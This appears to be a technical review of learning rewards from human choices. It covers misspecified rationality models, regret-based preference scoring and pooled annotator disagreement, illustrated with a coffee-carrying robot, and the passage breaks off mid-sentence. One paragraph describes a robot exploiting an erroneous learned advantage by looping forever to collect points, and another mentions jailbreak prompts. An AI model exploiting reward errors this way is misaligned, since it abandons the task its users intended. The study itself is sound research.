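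Reward learning can still work. People constantly infer what others want and often agree, so they presumably share many of these assumptions. Practical methods also assume some rule from the start. But the theorem means that a good fit to the data can't show that the assumed rule is right.

### What a chosen menu can and cannot repair

The theorem also applies to selections. If we treat the menu as the state and the pick as the action, a full record of someone's picks is a policy, and their selection rule is a planner. A rule that produces the recorded picks regardless of the reward is compatible with any reward.

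Being able to choose the menu helps a robot that assumes people dislike extra distance. Routes B and C differ only in length, so comparing them is useless for learning *k* but a good test of the rule. Under the robot's assumption, B is better, so someone who follows the usual rule picks B 95.3% of the time, and someone who follows the reversed rule picks it 4.7% of the time. One pick of B over C therefore raises the robot's belief in the usual rule from 0.5 to 0.953. If the person then picks B over A, the belief in *k* = 3 rises to 0.763, nearly as high as if the robot had known the rule from the start.

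The test can't show whether people pick the route they prefer, because someone who loves long routes but picks the one they like less would also choose B over C. Demonstrations contain similar tests, since a person who drives along B has passed up C. With selections, however, the robot can ask the question when it needs the answer and knows that both routes were on offer.

The robot can also use menus to detect more ordinary departures from the usual rule, such as judging routes only by length. To test for this, it can show two 6 m routes, one with no near steps and one with two. A person with *k* = 3 who judges by total score picks the clear route 99.8% of the time, while someone who judges only by length picks each route half the time.

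But if the person does pick each route half the time, we can't tell from any menu of routes whether they are indifferent to the laptop or mind it a great deal but don't look at it in the recordings. Merker and colleagues described the same ambiguity in demonstrations by people who neglect a feature.

### Learning the rule from data

One attempt to learn the rule instead of assuming it also uses questions with known answers. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) starts with a student who begins a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the student plans well would infer that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. A learner that corrects for the wrong bias may infer that the student enjoys late nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that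 inference might delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers need to make assumptions. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the reversed reward, so they also assume either that the learner knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

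The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. In the version with known rewards, the program first trains the network to reproduce the person's behaviour in the tasks whose rewards are known. It then freezes the network and, in each remaining task, adjusts the reward until the network's policy matches the person's. In the version without known rewards, the program learns the rewards and the planner from the same tasks while pushing the planner towards optimal behaviour.

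One study tested whether a neural network could learn how people plan while inferring their rewards, using simulated people moving around a grid. Some gave in to small rewards close by, some misjudged their chance of slipping, and some planned only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner could produce more accurate rewards than assuming the wrong one. However, the network was a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and this worsened the inferred rewards much more than learning the biases improved them. The researchers concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need something between a fully learned planner and a fixed assumption.

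That drawback depended on the planning networks of 2019, and a better network might change the result, but the assumptions would still be necessary. Relying on known rewards is especially difficult with real people. Researchers can give participants a goal, as Merker and colleagues did, but people may plan differently for an assigned goal than for their own.

### Knowing part of the rule

A learner may know what kind of bias a person has but not how strong it is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this case in *Human irrationality* by simulating biased people, altering one part of a standard planning calculation at a time. For example, some simulated people discounted the future too heavily, and others were too optimistic about uncertain outcomes. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so they could not have checked the inferred reward against it.

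When the learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, its estimate of the reward could end up worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than treating the person as noisy. A designer who knows that people tend to be short-sighted should therefore probably include short-sightedness in the model, even if its strength is a guess.

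They also found that biased people can be more informative than rational ones if the learner has the right model. In one example, a driver merges into a lane behind other cars. A rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they like going fast, because overtaking wouldn't benefit them in the end. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like speed, so the mistake reveals their preference.

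In small random environments, every bias tested, except one that exaggerated or shrank gains and losses, could improve learning at some strength when the learner knew the bias exactly. This resembles the advantage of noisy selections over perfect ones and has the same weakness, because the extra information comes entirely from knowing the form of the errors.

A robot can also detect signs that its model is wrong. The method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) infers β along with the reward. If someone keeps pushing a robot arm closer to the table and the robot has no feature for height above it, none of its candidate rewards explains the pushes well. The inferred β is then low, so the robot gives the pushes little weight instead of fitting one of its candidate rewards closely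 to them.

This check catches only errors that make the person look erratic. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise. A person who picks in reverse causes a worse problem, because −*R* explains their picks perfectly, so the robot would be confident in the wrong reward.

### How wrong a rule can safely be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so we need to know which errors are tolerable. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) answers this for demonstrations with unlimited data. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator finds the right optimal policies as long as the real person takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best ones most often. The probabilities can otherwise be anything, because the learner treats the most frequent action as the best one, which is correct for such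 a person.

This condition is generous, but it guarantees only that the learned reward gives the best policy in the same environment. If the reward also has to rank all the other policies correctly, the learner's model can be wrong only in β. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal demonstrations cannot tolerate any error in that assumption.

The corresponding condition for a comparison would be that the person picks the better option more than half the time. That can be enough to rank outcomes, but a ranking may not determine the best action, as in Knox and colleagues' gamble. Suppose another gamble wins 30 points one time in four and otherwise loses 8, so it is worth 1.5 points on average. A robot with the wrong link function for large differences might infer that the win is worth only 20 points. It would still rank winning above losing, but it would value the gamble at −1 and turn it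 down. A demonstrator who usually takes the gamble would have led a Boltzmann-based learner to correctly take it.

A learner can tolerate a wrong β only if it can rescale the whole reward. The coffee robot can't, because it fixes the penalty for distance at 1 point per metre. Suppose the person has *k* = 3 but picks carelessly, with β = 0.25. They choose B over A 73% of the time, and a robot that assumes β = 1 infers that *k* = 1.5. In the other room, it then takes the short way past the laptop and loses a point. If the robot also learned the penalty for distance, by asking about B and C, it would get 0.25 per metre and 0.75 per near step. Both are too small, but their ratio is right, so the robot would choose the right route every time.

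### Small errors and large ones

In their 2023 results, Skalse and Abate treated a learned reward as either right or wrong, and suggested that a slightly wrong discount factor would presumably lead to slightly wrong behaviour. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the error and found that it needn't be small.

Their measure first removes potential shaping and redistribution from each reward, then scales both rewards to the same size. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if the rewards are exact opposites. For a Boltzmann-based learner, they prove that the error is always below a chosen limit only if the person behaves exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person would with some other reward whose distance from the true one is within that limit. This condition covers every possible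 error in the selection rule, but it is hard to check for a real person.

The more practical results are discouraging. If the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the error will be below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the learned and true rewards. The same is true if the learner is wrong about where actions lead.

The window on route B shows how a small error in the discount factor can have a large effect. Suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the window has a potential of 10. Potential shaping then adds 9.8 points when the robot reaches the window and subtracts 10 when it leaves one step later. If the true discount factor is 0.98, the later subtraction is worth 9.8 points and the two cancel. If it is 0.99, the subtraction is worth 9.9 points, which leaves a penalty of 0.1. That penalty is negligible, but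 the data don't limit the potential. With a potential of 1,000, the penalty is 10 points, enough to change which route is best.

The theorem, like the earlier result about moving to a new environment, thus relies on the learner being free to choose extreme rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards might avoid the problem if the true reward is still among them. A learner with a few sensible features is probably much safer than the worst case. But the discount factor is a real source of error. Researchers' estimates of how people discount vary widely, and Skalse and Abate note evidence that people don't discount at a constant rate.

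They also prove that for any continuous model, including the Boltzmann one, an arbitrarily small change in the person's observed policy can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. This can happen when the person is almost indifferent. If someone picks B over A 50.1% of the time, a tiny change reverses the apparent preference. This is a large error by their measure because the measure rescales both rewards. The mistake would matter very little to a person who really is indifferent, but it could matter a lot to someone who cares strongly and chooses carelessly, and the robot can't easily tell these people apart.

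Selections avoid one of these problems because recordings show whether the coffee spilled, so the learner doesn't need to estimate how likely a spill was. This advantage disappears if the person judges the decisions instead of the results, as a regret-based rule assumes. A wrong discount factor can still cause problems when people compare whole trajectories, because those comparisons can also fail to reveal potential shaping.

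### Assuming the wrong menu

With demonstrations, the learner can also have the right selection rule but apply it to the wrong set of options, as the coffee robot did when it didn't know about the chair. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper packet concludes that the shopper prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

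Freedman and colleagues gave the robot and the person different menus in simulated grid worlds with patches of lava. In 24 cases of each kind, they measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's menu.

| Robot's assumed menu | Could the person choose the best route? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | 0.00 |
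| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

A negative loss means that the wrong menu happened to help. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes did no harm, but a few were disastrous, with losses as high as 24.7. The worst cases occur when the person can choose only among bad routes and the least bad one is the worst route on the robot's menu. The robot then concludes that the person wants the opposite of what they want. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large menu, which makes this less likely.

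*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) recommends the opposite. It considers a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee and can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. A robot that assumes the person could have kept the cup upright infers that they wanted to spill. The paper proves that, if the person makes no errors within their abilities, a robot that assumes too large a menu can become completely confident in the wrong reward, while one that assumes too small a menu will at worst learn nothing.

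The two recommendations fit different demonstrators. A large menu does little harm if the person was able to do the best thing, but it is risky if they weren't, as Freedman and colleagues' results also show. For a novice with a joystick, the small menu seems the better choice. The papers conflict on what happens when the menu is too small. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that the robot becomes too cautious, but in Freedman and colleagues' simulations it tended to become overconfident. This may be because the proof assumes error-free choices, while the simulated robots allowed for noise.

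Jonnavittula and Losey's program builds a small menu by generating versions of each demonstration that the person could easily have produced instead, with more noise, fewer joystick movements or steadier movements. When those versions spill more coffee than the demonstration did, the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. Ten students taught a real robot arm three tasks that the controls prevented them from doing properly. The robot learned more accurate rewards this way than when it assumed the students could demonstrate anything, and the students preferred the result.

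With selections, the robot has a record of the options it offered, but a milder form of the peanut problem can still occur. Someone who picks the best of eight clips may have watched only three of them properly, and the robot doesn't record which ones the person considered.

### People who are still learning

A person's selection rule can also change while the robot is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who chooses poorly at first and improves with experience, such as a viewer who tries different kinds of film before learning that they like thrillers.

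The first assumption is only that the person's average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. The robot can then do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest choice in each situation, but it can't recover the full reward. Optimal demonstrations don't reveal the full reward either. Someone who takes route B on the first day and never tries anything else satisfies the assumption whether *k* is 1.1 or 3, so the robot can't tell from their choices which value is right.

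The robot can learn more under the stronger assumption that the person makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on their current estimate of the reward, and that this estimate approaches the truth. It can then pool all the choices and infer the rewards from how often the person chose each option, as it would with any Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total error of the robot's estimates. If the person learns fast enough, the average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices, so halving it takes about four times as many choices.

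The limit is looser when the person rarely chooses some option, and early mistakes can then affect the estimate for a long time. Suppose a newcomer picks route A over B ten times before discovering how easily the cup spills, and from then on picks like someone with *k* = 3. The robot's estimate of *k* is only about 2.0 after 100 picks, 2.8 after 1,000 and 2.97 after 10,000. An experienced person would pick A so rarely that ten extra picks make a large difference. To ignore the early picks, the robot would have to know when the person had stopped learning.

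The simplest version of their model, in which someone chooses repeatedly from the same options, also applies to preference selections from a fixed menu. But it assumes that the person experiences the reward of each choice and learns from it. Someone who compares recordings of a robot carrying coffee doesn't drink the coffee or clean up a spill on the laptop, so they may keep misjudging the routes in the same way.

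## Proposed selection rules, tests on people, and methods that need no exact rule

A selection rule describes how a person scores each option and how error enters between the score and the pick. When the options are complete trips, the person can compare totals. Many learners instead show short clips, which leave out what happens afterwards. Researchers have proposed several scores that handle this gap differently, and a few of them have tested these scores on people. Others have looked for methods that don't require knowing the exact rule.

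### Four ways to score a clip

Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe but ends up heading straight for the wall, about to crash. In the second, it starts in danger and escapes with a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip. But someone who added up only the rewards inside each clip would pick the first, because the crash happens after that clip ends, while the scrape happens during the second.

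That sum is the partial return, which the standard method assumes people use. The alternative rules also depend on how good a state is. The value $V^*(s)$ is the expected return from state *s* onwards if the agent acts optimally, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action *a* and then acts optimally. Suppose a scrape loses 1 point and a crash loses 100. The crash is unavoidable by the end of the first clip, and the scrape is already unavoidable at the start of the second.

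| Score | Formula | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_t r_t$ | 0 | −1 |
| Regret (lower is better) | $\sum_t [V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)]$ | 100 | 0 |
| Change in expected return | $\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_T)-V^*(s_0)$ | −100 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_t r_t+V(s_T)$ | −100 | −1 |

Here $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the first and last states of the clip. Only partial return favours the car heading for the wall.

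Regret and change in expected return differ only in sign when chance plays no part, but otherwise they can differ in size and in which choice they favor. Suppose the driver in danger can swerve left, which avoids the crash nine times in ten, or right, which avoids it one time in ten. The driver swerves right and escapes with a scrape. The change in expected return is +9.9, because a scrape is better than the average result of swerving left. The regret is 79.2, because swerving right has a much worse average result than swerving left.

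The *V* in bootstrapped return has no star because it is the person's own estimate of what comes next, which may be wrong. Someone who hasn't noticed the wall gives the end of the first clip a value of 0, so they prefer that clip, which scores 0, to the other, which scores −1.

If two clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, all four scores give the same comparison, because the extra terms cancel. The coffee robot's questions about complete routes met these conditions. The scores give different comparisons for clips of a second or two, like those Christiano and colleagues used.

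### What regret would reveal

Knox and colleagues proposed regret partly because it would make people's picks more informative. They call a selection rule identifiable if unlimited comparisons between all segments of a given length always lead to a reward with the right set of optimal policies. They prove that regret is identifiable.

The proof starts from the fact that regret is never negative and is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. Unlimited comparisons therefore show which segments are tied for best, and those segments contain all the optimal actions. Any reward that reproduces the person's choices must have the same best segments, so it has the same optimal policies. The proof works whether or not the person makes errors, as long as they pick the segment with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly when two segments tie.

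Partial return fails this test in three settings. Two came up earlier: error-free picks, as in the gamble, and tasks of varying length, where a constant added to every step can go unnoticed. The third is single-step segments, from which the discount factor can't be inferred. Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 3 points two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later reward is worth 0.75 and the agent should take the point now. With 0.9, it is worth 2.43 and the agent should wait. A person comparing single steps by reward prefers 3 to 1 in both cases. Regret depends on the value of future states, which depends on the discount factor.

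Oddly, however, if the gamble is worth taking, a person who judges by regret considers losing it exactly as good as winning it, and prefers both to playing safe. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how they are trained and asked.

Learning from selections also loses some of its benefits when people judge by regret. Regret is the negative of the sum of the advantages in the formula for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, so a person who judges by regret applies a demonstrator's rule to someone else's actions. Their selections therefore leave the same ambiguities as those demonstrations, and the learned reward may fail in a new environment.

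Scoring clips by regret also makes the computation harder, because the learner needs the best possible return from each state under every reward it considers, and so has to plan repeatedly. Knox and colleagues avoid most of this planning by preparing a set of policies in advance. For each candidate reward, they estimate a state's value from whichever of those policies would do best there. Their method still requires knowing where actions lead, which the standard method doesn't.

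### A test on fifty people

To find out which score people use, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and each move loses 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. They recruited people online, taught them these rewards as sums of money and let them drive the van. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

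They measured fit by the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better.

| Rule | Loss | Typical probability given to the person's actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column shows the geometric average that each loss implies. Regret fits better, but both rules predict individual answers poorly. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the clip in which the van's position improved more, so they were using information that partial return leaves out.

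Assuming regret also led to better behaviour, mainly when data were scarce. The researchers divided the answers into training sets of different sizes and called a policy near-optimal if it got at least 90% of the way from random behaviour to the best possible. With about 18 to 90 answers per set, assuming regret produced near-optimal policies more often than assuming partial return. With about 180 or more, both rules always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret-based ones nearly always had slightly higher returns. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help partial return, and without those pairs the policies based on it did worse than random behaviour.

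In a separate test on 100 randomly generated grids, a program made picks that followed each rule exactly, and rewards were then learned from those picks using the same rule. The regret rule did better with every amount of data tested, so its advantage doesn't come only from describing people more accurately.

The study with people used one map with no random events, so it couldn't distinguish regret from change in expected return. It shows that people consider what could happen after a clip ends, but not whether they make allowance for bad luck when they judge it.

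### Using an advantage as a reward

The many systems that assume partial return often work, which is surprising if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* offers an explanation. When the picks come from regret, the number that the standard method fits to each step is that step's advantage, so the learner learns an advantage function and treats it as a reward.

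With *k* = 3, routes A, B and C score −10, −6 and −9. The advantages of setting off along them are therefore −4, 0 and −3, and every later step has an advantage of 0 because the robot has no more choices to make. A robot that treats these numbers as rewards still takes route B. This works in general because the best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and no action has a higher one, so always taking the best action gives the highest possible total, 0. An agent may also learn faster this way, since it finds out immediately whether a decision was good. In simulations, agents did learn faster from the advantages than from the true reward.

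The mistake becomes harmful when the learned advantages contain errors. If the numbers around a small loop should add up to 0 or less but the learner estimates +0.1, the robot can collect points forever by repeating the loop. If every loop totals less than 0, the robot will finish the task as soon as it can, even if the person wanted it to continue. The researchers compared agents that planned with the learned numbers as rewards against agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which did better in 73 of them. The fix for the undetected constant, extending clips past the end of the task with steps worth 0, moved the best action's score in each state closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem.

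An advantage also doesn't transfer to another room. The −4 for route A combines the route's length and near steps with the length of the best alternative, and a robot can't separate the three.

This interpretation can justify a common practice in training language models. Developers usually train a model to give the highest-scoring answer at each turn of a conversation and ignore later turns, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This is short-sighted if the scores are rewards, but correct if they are advantages, because advantages already include the effect on later turns. Whether the practice is justified therefore depends on how people made their picks.

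### Separating goals from mistaken beliefs

The regret rule assumes that the person knows which actions are best. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that people often want help from an AI system because they don't know this. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left side of the grid will reappear on the right, so they prefer a clip in which it moves left. A learner that knows the real map and assumes the person chose by regret concludes that they want the robot to be at the left edge.

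Marklund and Van Roy instead fit two functions to the picks, a reward *r* and a value *V*, using the bootstrapped return as the score. *V* then captures the person's mistake about the map, and *r* still rewards reaching the treasure. The agent keeps *r*, discards *V* and makes its own plans.

Comparing clips that stop at different points shows whether someone wants a thing for itself or for what they expect to follow, because every step of a clip contributes a reward but only the last state contributes a value. For example, a chess player who cares only about winning prefers a clip that ends with the capture of the opponent's queen. If the clip continues until the player loses anyway, the capture no longer makes the player prefer it.

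They prove what they call an alignment theorem for tasks that never end. It assumes that the person's preferences among complete futures follow some reward, and that the person judges each clip by imagining one consistent way for the world to continue. The imagined continuation can be completely wrong, but the person must expect the effects of any clip to wear off eventually. Adding imaginary states can sometimes remove the need for this last condition. Under these conditions, some pair of *r* and *V* fits the picks, and in any pair that fits, *r* ranks all possible futures as the person would.

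They also worked out what happens when the person uses one score and the learner assumes another. The table shows whether unlimited data would produce a reward that matches the person's goals, assuming the agent knows how the world works.

| The person judges by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
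| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption because it includes partial return as the special case where *V* is 0 everywhere. It can't correct for the case in the third row, where the person's mistakes affect the score of every step.

The drawback is that the method needs a lot of data. In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, two simulated people wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one believed that the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had made the problem harder by excluding pairs of clips that ended on the same square. Such pairs speed up learning because the values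 cancel, so a designer who can choose the clips should include them.

Marklund and Van Roy didn't test their rule on people. They note that the rewards Christiano and colleagues fitted to real people's choices reflected events that those people expected but hadn't yet seen, which suggests that the people were looking ahead.

This approach depends on recordings of both what the agent did and what happened. An ordinary demonstration of someone walking left shows that they thought going left was a good idea, but not how they would have judged the result. Marklund and Van Roy therefore suggest that separating goals from beliefs may require weaker assumptions with selections than with demonstrations.

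### Teaching people the rule

A designer can try to get people to follow the rule that the learner assumes, instead of finding the rule that they already follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this in the van game. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, trained people to calculate one of these scores, or changed only the wording of the question, which was ordinarily "Which path do you prefer?"

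| Intervention | Intended rule | People in the group | Shift towards the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | Partial return | 39 | Significant |
| Displaying the score | Regret | 43 | Significant |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | Significant |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Significant |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 | Significant |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 | None |
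| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | 9 | Significant but small |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 9 | Not significant |

Displaying the score isn't a practical method, because calculating it requires already knowing the reward. People can learn to calculate regret in a game with known rewards, but they need to use the skill on tasks where nobody has written the rewards down. The most important test was therefore the different game, with a spaceship in place of the van, and regret training didn't carry over to it. The researchers suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second game, and the regret-trained group did report more trouble concentrating.

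There was also less room for improvement with regret, because untrained people in the new game already followed it more closely than people trained in partial return followed partial return. This is further evidence that regret is closer to what people do naturally.

To test the wording of the question, the researchers ran another experiment in which tunnels moved the van to a random place. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by change in expected return. People didn't shift significantly towards that rule, but they did shift significantly towards regret. Wording evidently affects how people choose, but designers can't yet predict its effect well enough to rely on it.

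Most of the interventions somewhat improved the learned reward when the learner assumed the intended rule. One exception was training in partial return, after which people followed the rule more closely but the learned reward got worse. The researchers attribute this to partial return's failure to identify the reward, since people can follow a rule faithfully and still give the learner too little information.

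These groups were small, and the statistical tests appear to count each answer separately, although each person gave dozens. The results for nine or ten people are therefore less certain than they look. The researchers judged the improvement in learned rewards by comparing curves on a graph.

They also suggest asking for judgements of both outcomes and decisions, since the two can complement each other, much as comparisons and demonstrations do in the gamble.

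Teaching could also help with demonstrations. A designer can let people practise with the joystick or, as Merker and colleagues did, tell them which feature they have been neglecting. Demonstrations have no close equivalent to rewording a question, though asking someone to show how the robot should drive might get a different result from asking them to drive.

### Learning without a link function

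Two recent methods leave the other part of the selection rule, the link function, unspecified. One of them, *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025), also does not learn a reward. It improves a policy directly by repeating three steps.

1. It makes a small random change to the policy's parameters.
2. It collects trips made with the old and new versions, and asks which are better.
3. If most answers favour the new version, it moves the parameters in the direction of the change. Otherwise, it moves them in the opposite direction.

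The program uses only the sign of the difference between the two policies, so it doesn't matter how strongly a given difference affects people's picks. The method still assumes that people judge by the average return of the trips they see, and that a better average always makes a pick more likely. It also assumes that the link function is smooth, symmetrical and not flat at zero, and that small changes to the parameters have smooth effects on the return. Under these conditions, Zhang and Ying prove that the program approaches a policy that no small change would noticeably improve, though it may not be the best policy overall.

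A majority vote can also favour the wrong policy. The gamble that wins 30 points one time in four and otherwise loses 8 is better on average than a safe action worth 0. But an accurate judge who compares one gamble with one safe trip at a time will choose the safe trip three quarters of the time. Zhang and Ying propose showing the judge batches of trips instead. In batches of 100, the gambles have the better average about 79% of the time. Few people could judge the average of 100 trips, and Zhang and Ying acknowledge this by saying that smaller batches are preferable.

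The method was tested on two simulated robots, with a program answering the questions. The closest competing method, ZPG, works similarly but uses an assumed link function to estimate the size of each difference.

| Robot | Link function used for the answers | Return with ZPG | Return with Sign-SZPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah | As ZPG assumed | 1,734 | 1,589 |
| Running cheetah | Different | 1,346 | 1,542 |
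| Hopper | As ZPG assumed | 3,079 | 3,055 |
| Hopper | Different | 2,831 | 3,006 |

Using only the sign slightly hurts performance when the assumed link function is right and improves it when the link function is wrong. The standard method of fitting a reward model did far worse than either approach, even with the right link function, so the link function wasn't its main problem in these tests. All the programs started from a policy that copied expert demonstrations. Sign-SZPO needed a new answer for every update, and it produces no reward that could be reused elsewhere.

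Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, keeps more of the information in the answers. The method is for language models, where *s* is a prompt and *a* and *a′* are two answers. It looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that stay within a set distance of a default policy $\pi_0$. With the usual measure of distance, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(a'\mid s)}{\pi_0(a'\mid s)}=\frac{r(s,a)-r(s,a')}{\lambda},$$

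where λ is a positive constant. The left side is a single number for each pair, called the index. If people's picks depend only on the difference in reward, they depend only on the index. DPO fits this index by assuming the Bradley-Terry curve. Kallus lets the curve take any increasing shape and fits the policy and the curve together.

This can work because equal rates of picking imply equal gaps, whatever the curve. If people pick B over A as often as they pick C over B, the two gaps must be the same size, so C is twice as far above A as B is. With enough such comparisons, the learner can build a scale.

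Kallus develops three versions. The first finds, for each candidate policy, the increasing curve that best fits the picks. The second estimates the curve by averaging the picks at each value of the index. The third looks for a policy whose index tends to be higher when people picked the first answer than when they picked the second, and doesn't need to estimate a curve.

The averaging version can't initially distinguish a reward from its negative, because it allows the estimated curve to slope downwards. Kallus fixes this by using separate data to check that a higher index goes with more picks. The check relies on the method's assumption that people pick the better answer more often, so the argument that data alone can't reveal what someone wants still applies.

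The method also requires that the set of policies include the best one and that the answers people compare cover those the default policy would give. The comparisons must be varied enough to determine the scale. Most importantly, the same curve must apply to every pair. If some pairs are more confusing than others, equal rates no longer imply equal gaps. The picks may then show only which answer in each pair is better, which is consistent with many different rewards. Signs are enough for Sign-SZPO because it only has to determine whether its latest change was an improvement, not recover a policy from a fixed set of answers.

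In a simulation with 1,000 preferences, all the methods did well when the Bradley-Terry curve was correct. As the true curve became flatter in the middle, so that small differences hardly affected the picks, DPO got steadily worse and the averaging version stayed the best. A small test with a language model showed a similar pattern, although the averaging and curve-fitting versions were less stable. A program generated the picks in both tests, so neither measures how far real people's link functions are from Bradley-Terry.

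These methods require comparisons, so they can't use demonstrations directly. They are also less necessary for learning from demonstrations, because Skalse and Abate showed that a learner can find the best policy if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities.

### People who disagree

All these rules describe how one person chooses, but developers usually pool answers from many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but isn't available to the learner, such as who answered, what instructions they had and what mood they were in.

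Suppose 70% of a household has *k* = 0.5 and 30% has *k* = 3, and nobody makes mistakes. Then 70% pick A over B, everyone picks B over C, and 70% pick A over C. No single set of scores fits these choices under any increasing link function. If A scores higher than B, it is also further above C, so people should pick A over C at least as often as B over C. So leaving the link function unrestricted, as Kallus does, doesn't solve the problem of mixed annotators.

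A learner that assumes Bradley-Terry will still produce scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the learner can give each option its own score and sees every pair equally often, it ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others on average. In the household, A wins 70% of its comparisons, B wins 65% and C wins 15%. The robot therefore takes route A, even though A's average score across the household (−6.5) is lower than B's (−6). The few people who mind the laptop mind it a great deal, but the Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people feel.

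The result also depends on which bad options the robot asks about. Suppose the robot also asks about a route E that is 9.5 m long and clear of the laptop. Everyone prefers B to E, but the 30% who mind the laptop prefer E to A. A still wins 70% of its comparisons, while B now wins 77%, so adding E, which nobody wants, makes the robot switch to B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more serious example, a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. The trained chatbot mentions the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms students who need the money.

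Pooling also gives people a reason to lie. With route E included, the 70% who want route A could get it by claiming to prefer C and E to B. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which annotators changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it what they considered the right norms.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the learner predict a distribution of scores for each option instead of one number. For the household, route A would have a wide spread and route B a narrow one, so a cautious robot would choose B. They tested this on a set of chatbot comparisons in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Without being told about the two criteria, the learner identified answers on which they conflicted. Penalising those answers made it much less likely to favour responses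 to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Someone still has to decide whose preferences should count when the method detects disagreement.

Pooled demonstrations need the same kind of remedy. If 70% of the household's trips use route A and 30% use route B, a maximum-entropy learner with β = 1 estimates *k* = 0.55 and treats the careful minority as people who often make mistakes. However, people should be easier to distinguish using demonstrations than using comparisons. A single trip down the corridor with ten objects shows whether one person avoids all of them, while a single comparison reveals very little about who answered it.

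## Learning separate costs and limits

Some people wouldn't want the coffee robot to pass the laptop however long the detour was. A price per near step can't express this, so it is more natural to treat near steps as a separate cost with its own limit. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent looks for the policy π that solves

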